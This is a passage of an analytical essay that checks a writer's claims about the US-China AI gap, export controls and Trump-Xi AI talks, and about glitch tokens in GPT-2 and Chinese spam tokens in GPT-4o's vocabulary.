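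All three explanations would lead to the same stilted prose, so reading more of it won't show which is right. Lao Mein proposed checking whether non-Chinese models reasoned in better Chinese, and vaguely remembered that OpenAI's o1 did. But OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the comparison would have provided little evidence. He also planned to look for translated-sounding phrases in the model's vocabulary, though he expected to find none even if he was right.

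Research on language mixing has since made the explanations that don't depend on translated data more plausible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained purely by rewarding correct answers began mixing languages in its reasoning. When the company added a reward for sticking to one language, the model's performance fell slightly. So rewarding correct answers can by itself produce reasoning that no native speaker would write. But mixing two languages is a different fault from writing one in the style of the other, and QwQ's training data remains unpublished.

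### The gap at the end of 2026

By December 2026 the best Chinese models were a few months behind the best American ones on most measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of a model's weights (its trained parameters) a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, matching a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. On 3 December it still led all open-weight models and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

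Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, which cuts the delay to 52 days. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another index that day, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Other estimates put the gap between open and closed models higher. Epoch AI finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026, and *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months. All these estimates depend on release dates, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

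InternLM's developers claimed parity with GPT-3.5 at least six months after OpenAI had released it. By the same measure, the gap at release is now about two months, so Lao Mein was right about the direction. It is harder to say whether the *algorithmic* gap has closed. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts America's total computing power at ten times China's. A country that stays only a few months behind with so much less hardware must be using it well. But Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries, which a count of the chips inside China would not include.

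In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs America's export controls, acted against that practice, saying it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one.

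The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they could repeat InternLM's 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks. So the rule covers data centres far smaller than those that train today's leading models.

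### The talks of autumn 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Lao Mein's scientist would have no easier time with his friend in the Politburo now than in 2023. Yet the two governments are talking about AI, and their public positions are nearly the reverse of those he gave them. At their September summit in Washington, Xi said AI must always stay under human control, while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

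Xi's words are weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits. A country slightly behind gains when the country ahead slows down, so it has little to lose by calling for restraint, and Lao Mein had warned against reading much into agreeable statements from Beijing. Still, Xi now speaks of a danger that Lao Mein's game assumed Beijing did not see.

The agreements are small. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's list of results from September, includes a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published in *Time*, Campbell (2026) had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers.

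After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

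Neither the September list nor Bessent's account mentions a limit on AI capabilities. China has therefore not had to choose between a treaty and first place, so Lao Mein's prediction about that choice remains untested.

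## What he found in the vocabularies of GPT-2 and GPT-4o

Lao Mein's claims about tokens are easier to check than his claims about Beijing, because OpenAI has published all three of its vocabularies and anyone can download GPT-2 and OpenWebText.

On 20 September 2024, Lao Mein published the first of two posts on GPT-2's glitch tokens. He had started from the list of about 140 in *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch Token Archaeology* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023), an attempt to trace where the tokens came from. He searched OpenWebText for passages containing each token. He also prompted GPT-2 with tokens, hoping that its output would resemble the text in which the token had originally appeared. After several days he had an explanation for almost every token.

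### Leftovers in GPT-2's vocabulary

He took the token " practition" as a personal challenge. It is plainly part of a common word, yet it is a glitch token in GPT-2. Lao Mein noticed that " practitioner" and " practitioners" were tokens too. In OpenWebText, the token " practitioners" occurs in 14,646 files, while " practition" occurs in 13, mostly by accident, as in the misspelling "practitioneers" or a word split by a stray line break. Similarly, "ortunately" occurs in 14 files and " fortunately" in 10,768.

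When he asked about this in a comment thread, another user replied that " practition" was a leftover merge from byte-pair encoding, like "ma" in the toy vocabulary. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, Lao Mein named these leftovers BPE subtoken artifacts (BSAs). *LiteToken* (February 2026) studies the same leftovers and proposes removing them. Lao Mein had far fewer examples, but he had already connected the leftovers to glitches in a particular model.

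One of the 13 cases confused him because he had thought that BPE always took the longest token available. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the misspelling " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", not " practitioner" and "r". The tokenizer applies its merges in order, lowest ID first, so "err" (ID 8,056) forms before " practitioner" (ID 32,110) can. That leaves no separate "er" to join to " practition".

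The post labels its counts as frequencies, but in the comments Lao Mein described them as counts of files, and each OpenWebText file is an archive of several hundred web pages. His most common example, " behavior", occurs in 20,609 files, which is practically all of them, and presumably many times in each. So the real difference in frequency between the leftovers and the full words is larger than the difference in his counts.

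He thought that tokens began to glitch when they appeared in fewer than about 15 files. GPT-2 mostly handled " volunte" (34 files) and " behavi" (65) normally. But four tokens are too few to establish a threshold. Also, "ertodd", a fragment of the username petertodd, is a well-known glitch token and appears in 125 files.

Lao Mein was surprised that OpenAI had kept such tokens, since he considered them easy to find and remove. Removing them is slightly harder than he implied, because the tokenizer has to form " practition" before it can form " practitioner". A developer would have to keep the merge but drop the token, then decide how to split the misspelling "practitioneers".

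### Guessing rarity from token IDs

He also proposed a way to find likely glitch tokens from the vocabulary alone, by checking whether a fragment's ID is close to the ID of a longer token that contains it. If a fragment almost never occurs outside one longer string, the two are about equally frequent, so BPE creates them at nearly the same time and their IDs are close together. The table applies this test to seven tokens from his post.

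| Token | Token ID | A longer token containing it | Its ID | Gap | Count for the shorter token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " TheNitrome" | 42,089 | " TheNitromeFan" | 42,090 | 1 | 0 |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | 40,241 | "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 40,242 | 1 | 0 |
| "ertodd" | 36,481 | " petertodd" | 37,444 | 963 | 125 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 42,202 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43,453 | 1,251 | 0 |
| "ortunately" | 4,690 | "fortunately" | 6,668 | 1,978 | 14 |
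| " volunte" | 7,105 | " volunteers" | 11,661 | 4,556 | 34 |
| " practition" | 17,629 | " practitioners" | 24,068 | 6,439 | 13 |

The test works well on long, strange strings. For example, the last three steps in building "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" have consecutive IDs, but the piece "oreAnd" comes 21 places before them. Lao Mein inferred that "oreAnd" must occasionally occur elsewhere, then found it in program code, inside names such as "IgnoreAndReturn" and "RestoreAndExit".

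But the test fails on the token that started the investigation. " practition" has the widest gap in the table, wider than " volunte", which behaves normally. When BPE created " practition", the fragment's count included both "practitioner" and "practitioners". Each word was less frequent than the two combined, so BPE created their tokens thousands of merges later. Once both words had their own tokens, the fragment's token was almost never used. So a small gap can reveal a fragment that appears in only one word, but the test misses fragments shared by several common words.

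Lao Mein was also puzzled by the gap between "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". He guessed that BPE had processed only a few of this Reddit user's posts at first and more of them later. But BPE counts over the whole text before each merge, so the order of the posts doesn't matter. His own post contains a better explanation. Reddit often prints a username after "u/" with no space, and the tokenizer then splits it into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". Each case adds to the count for "GoldMagikarp" but not for " SolidGoldMagikarp", which starts with a space.

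He doubted that the leftover fragments would cause the same trouble in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even though " practition" is in both vocabularies. He expected that, because of misspellings, line breaks and uncommon variants, even the rarest fragments had appeared often enough in training to avoid glitches. That is plausible for models trained on much more text, but he didn't test it.

### Garbled text and the capital of France

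Some glitch tokens are not rare. One is "ÃÂ" repeated until it is 64 characters long. Such strings appear when software misreads the bytes of a character, saves the result and repeats the mistake, producing more garbage each time. Lao Mein found 9,468 instances of the token in OpenWebText, all from archive.org. One page had 200,000 characters of it, enough for about 3,000 instances. The vocabulary also has versions of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters, because BPE keeps joining neighbouring pieces in a long run of identical ones.

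The *Glitch Token Catalog*, which he posted the next day, has a more extreme case, the string "@#&amp;", which occurs 3,299 times in a single document. A raw count would make this token look well trained, but a model learns almost nothing about how to use a token elsewhere when it appears in only one document.

Lao Mein also inserted out-of-place glitch tokens, a run of "ÃÂ", into the middle of the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and compared the results with those for the clean prompt. With the glitch tokens, GPT-2 completed the sentence once with France and once with the world's most populous Arab country. Without them, it completed the sentence once with France and once with the European Union. He concluded that GPT-2 mostly ignores glitch tokens that are out of place. The results are consistent with that, but he showed only two continuations for each prompt, and GPT-2 was so unreliable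 on the clean prompt that a moderate effect would have been hard to notice.

"ertodd" did have an effect. Two of the three continuations he showed were about Bitcoin or cryptocurrency, which was also the subject of the spam he believed the token came from. He thought GPT-2 had learned to give usernames, dividers and encoding errors little weight because they rarely help to predict the next word of ordinary English. The model failed spectacularly when a prompt put a "spotlight" on the token, for example by asking what "ertodd" was. This would explain why Rumbelow and Watkins, who asked models to repeat the tokens, saw such strange behaviour. But a model can't learn to ignore a token that never occurred in its training data. The model may have ignored any such token in the Paris test because the token's untrained embedding resembled nothing in particular.

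His evidence is weakest for the most famous tokens. " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" don't occur in OpenWebText, so he had to rely on GPT-2's continuations and on tokens with nearby IDs. The continuations sounded like Reddit posts, and one mentioned "this subreddit". The nearby tokens included " fundamentalist", " Racial" and several three-digit numbers, which he took as signs of political argument and counting on Reddit. But nearby IDs show only that BPE merged the strings at about the same time. He also could not get GPT-2 to count, which is what both users were known for.

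The first post left two tokens unexplained, "?????-" and a doubled version of it. Unlike almost all the others, they could trigger strange output when used alone as the prompt. GPT-2 sometimes continued with an ordinary sentence and sometimes with lines of dashes and semicolons.

### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

In the comments under the post, Lao Mein pointed out that GPT-4o's vocabulary, o200k_base, has a token for every number below 1,000 and none for larger numbers. He guessed that OpenAI had removed the larger ones by hand. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's tokenizer code splits any run of digits into groups of at most three before merging starts, so a longer number can never become a token. Lao Mein blamed the missing tokens for GPT-4o's poor multiplication. Their absence may have made arithmetic harder, but OpenAI's later reasoning models kept the same vocabulary and became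 far better at mathematics.

Gwern reminded Lao Mein that o200k_base, GPT-4o's vocabulary, was full of Chinese pornographic spam, which others had reported in May 2024, within days of the model's release. Lao Mein couldn't find any, then realised that he had been looking at cl100k_base, the vocabulary of GPT-4. He described that list as very clean by comparison, with every Chinese token either common conversational Chinese or related to programming. He thought that "something like 1⁄3" of the Chinese tokens in o200k_base were spam.

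Lao Mein is a native reader of Chinese, and many of the tokens need a native reader to judge them. For example, 青青草 means "green grass" but is also the name of a well-known pornographic app. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 12 native speakers classify the Chinese tokens using Google results. They counted a token as polluted if it was related to pornography, online gambling, unofficial game servers or online video sites, or if it was a phrase too odd to be useful.

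The published shares differ widely because they describe different groups of tokens. Press reports in May 2024 looked at the 100 longest tokens. Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives more than 23 per cent for tokens of over two characters, but their detailed figures show that this share applies to tokens of two or more. The row for exactly two characters was calculated by subtraction.

| Chinese tokens in o200k_base | Number | Polluted | Share |
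|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more characters | 3,920 | 912 | 23% |
| Exactly two characters | about 2,260 | 139 | 6% |
| Three or more characters | about 1,660 | 773 | 47% |
| The 100 longest | 100 | over 90 | over 90% |

The share rises with length because most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, while advertisements repeat the same long phrases across thousands of pages. Lao Mein didn't say which tokens he counted. If he meant all Chinese tokens, a third is too high, since including single characters would bring the share below 23 per cent. A third is a reasonable impression for someone reading mainly the longer entries.

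Zhang and colleagues confirm his description of GPT-4's vocabulary, cl100k_base. They found no polluted tokens of three or more characters in it, but it has few Chinese tokens of that length. Llama 3's vocabulary consists of cl100k_base plus 28,000 more tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' percentages imply that it has only about 104 Chinese tokens that long, so cl100k_base can't have more. At GPT-4o's rate, about half of 104 would still have been polluted, so the small number of long tokens doesn't fully explain why cl100k_base has no polluted ones.

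### Did GPT-4o train on the spam?

A vocabulary is good evidence of what was in the text used to build it. BPE only creates a token for 大发快三, a gambling game, if the phrase or its pieces appear often enough to be merged, so OpenAI must have run BPE on text with a lot of Chinese spam. But the developers could have removed the spam before training the model, and Gwern and Lao Mein disagreed about whether they had.

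Gwern thought OpenAI's researchers had been in a hurry, built the vocabulary from uncleaned text, cleaned the text afterwards and never checked the vocabulary again. If GPT-4o had trained on that much spam, he would have expected it to turn up in the model's output, especially when researchers tricked models into reciting their training data. Lao Mein replied that the paper on this trick dated from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o, when GPT-4 still had normal Chinese tokens. Gwern said that people had presumably kept trying since then. Lao Mein doubted it, because access to GPT-4 was restricted in China and he had seen no discussion of the idea on Chinese forums.

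As devil's advocate, Lao Mein suggested that OpenAI might have wanted the spam tokens. Suppose a page has useful text surrounded by gambling advertisements. If 大发快三 is split into characters, training on each advertisement changes the embeddings of four characters that also appear in everyday words, including 大 ("big") and 快 ("fast"). If the phrase is a single token, most of that change goes into an embedding used only for that phrase. The model could then learn to ignore the token and still benefit from the rest of the page.

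The mechanism could work to some extent, though the spam would still affect the rest of the network, which all tokens share. One could test it by training two small models on the same spam-filled text, with and without the spam tokens, but neither man did. Even if the tokens helped, that wouldn't show that OpenAI had planned it, because BPE produces them automatically. Gwern answered with a *Wall Street Journal* story about Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Meta had ordered 27,000 questions and answers from it and found that contractors had written many of them with ChatGPT. If a company whose whole business was data could be that careless, he argued, so could OpenAI. Lao Mein replied that he was starting to see the point.

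Later experiments suggest that neither account is quite right. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to repeat Chinese tokens exactly. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96 per cent of the normal tokens but only 54 per cent of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several smaller tokens, repeated all of them. So the single tokens cause the failures, not the phrases themselves, as Gwern's account predicts. But GPT-4o still repeated more than half of the polluted tokens correctly, and when it failed, it tended to produce other polluted tokens, which would be unlikely if it had never been trained on the spam.

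Zhang and colleagues therefore think the spam was present in the first and largest stage of training and missing from the later ones. They give the example of a Chinese news page from mC4, a public collection of web text. The article is normal, but spam appears above and below it, and the page contains 大发快三 67 times. A filter that keeps or removes whole pages could easily keep this one. Spam might survive cleaning in this way, but the example doesn't establish that OpenAI's data contained similar pages.

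### From a token ID to half a per cent

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam there was. They chose the five-character Chinese name of a Japanese porn star, which is token 185,946 in o200k_base. Three fragments of the name are also tokens and occur in nothing else. These fragments are BPE subtoken artifacts like those Lao Mein had found in GPT-2.

The estimate starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Since BPE creates frequent tokens first, a token's ID can stand in for its rank. On four public text collections they fitted the frequency *F* of a token with ID *i* to the curve

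*F*(*i*) = *e*ᵃ × *i*ᵇ

where *b* is negative, so that frequency falls as the ID rises. For token 185,946, the curve gave a share of 0.000085 per cent of the Chinese text. They then measured how much of a typical page containing the name the name itself makes up. The published figures imply about one part in 5,900. Dividing the first number by the second gives pages making up about 0.5 per cent of the text.

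As a check, they added such pages to the Pile, another public collection, at a rate of 0.5 per cent and built a new vocabulary. The name received ID 181,497, close to its real ID. Clearly higher or lower rates moved it further away.

The check shows that 0.5 per cent is possible, but GPT-4o's training text may have been very different from the Pile. When they tried their method on mC4, where they could count the pollution directly, it estimated 3.13 per cent, while the true figure was 2.14. It is also unclear what the 0.5 per cent is a share of. In one place they describe it as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, but in the check they mixed the pages into a largely English collection.

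Their most striking claim is that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". The two tokens have similar IDs (185,946 and 188,633), so by their own method they should be about equally frequent. Nearly all the difference seems to come from weighting each token by its length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two. It would still be odd for a porn star's name to be as common as "hello".

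OpenAI was still using the vocabulary in new models 15 months after the spam became public. Zhang and colleagues list o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini among the models that use it, and in August 2025 they added GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. GPT-4.1, released almost a year after the first reports, could repeat only 52 per cent of the polluted tokens. The list doesn't cover OpenAI's later models, so it's unclear from it whether they still have these tokens.
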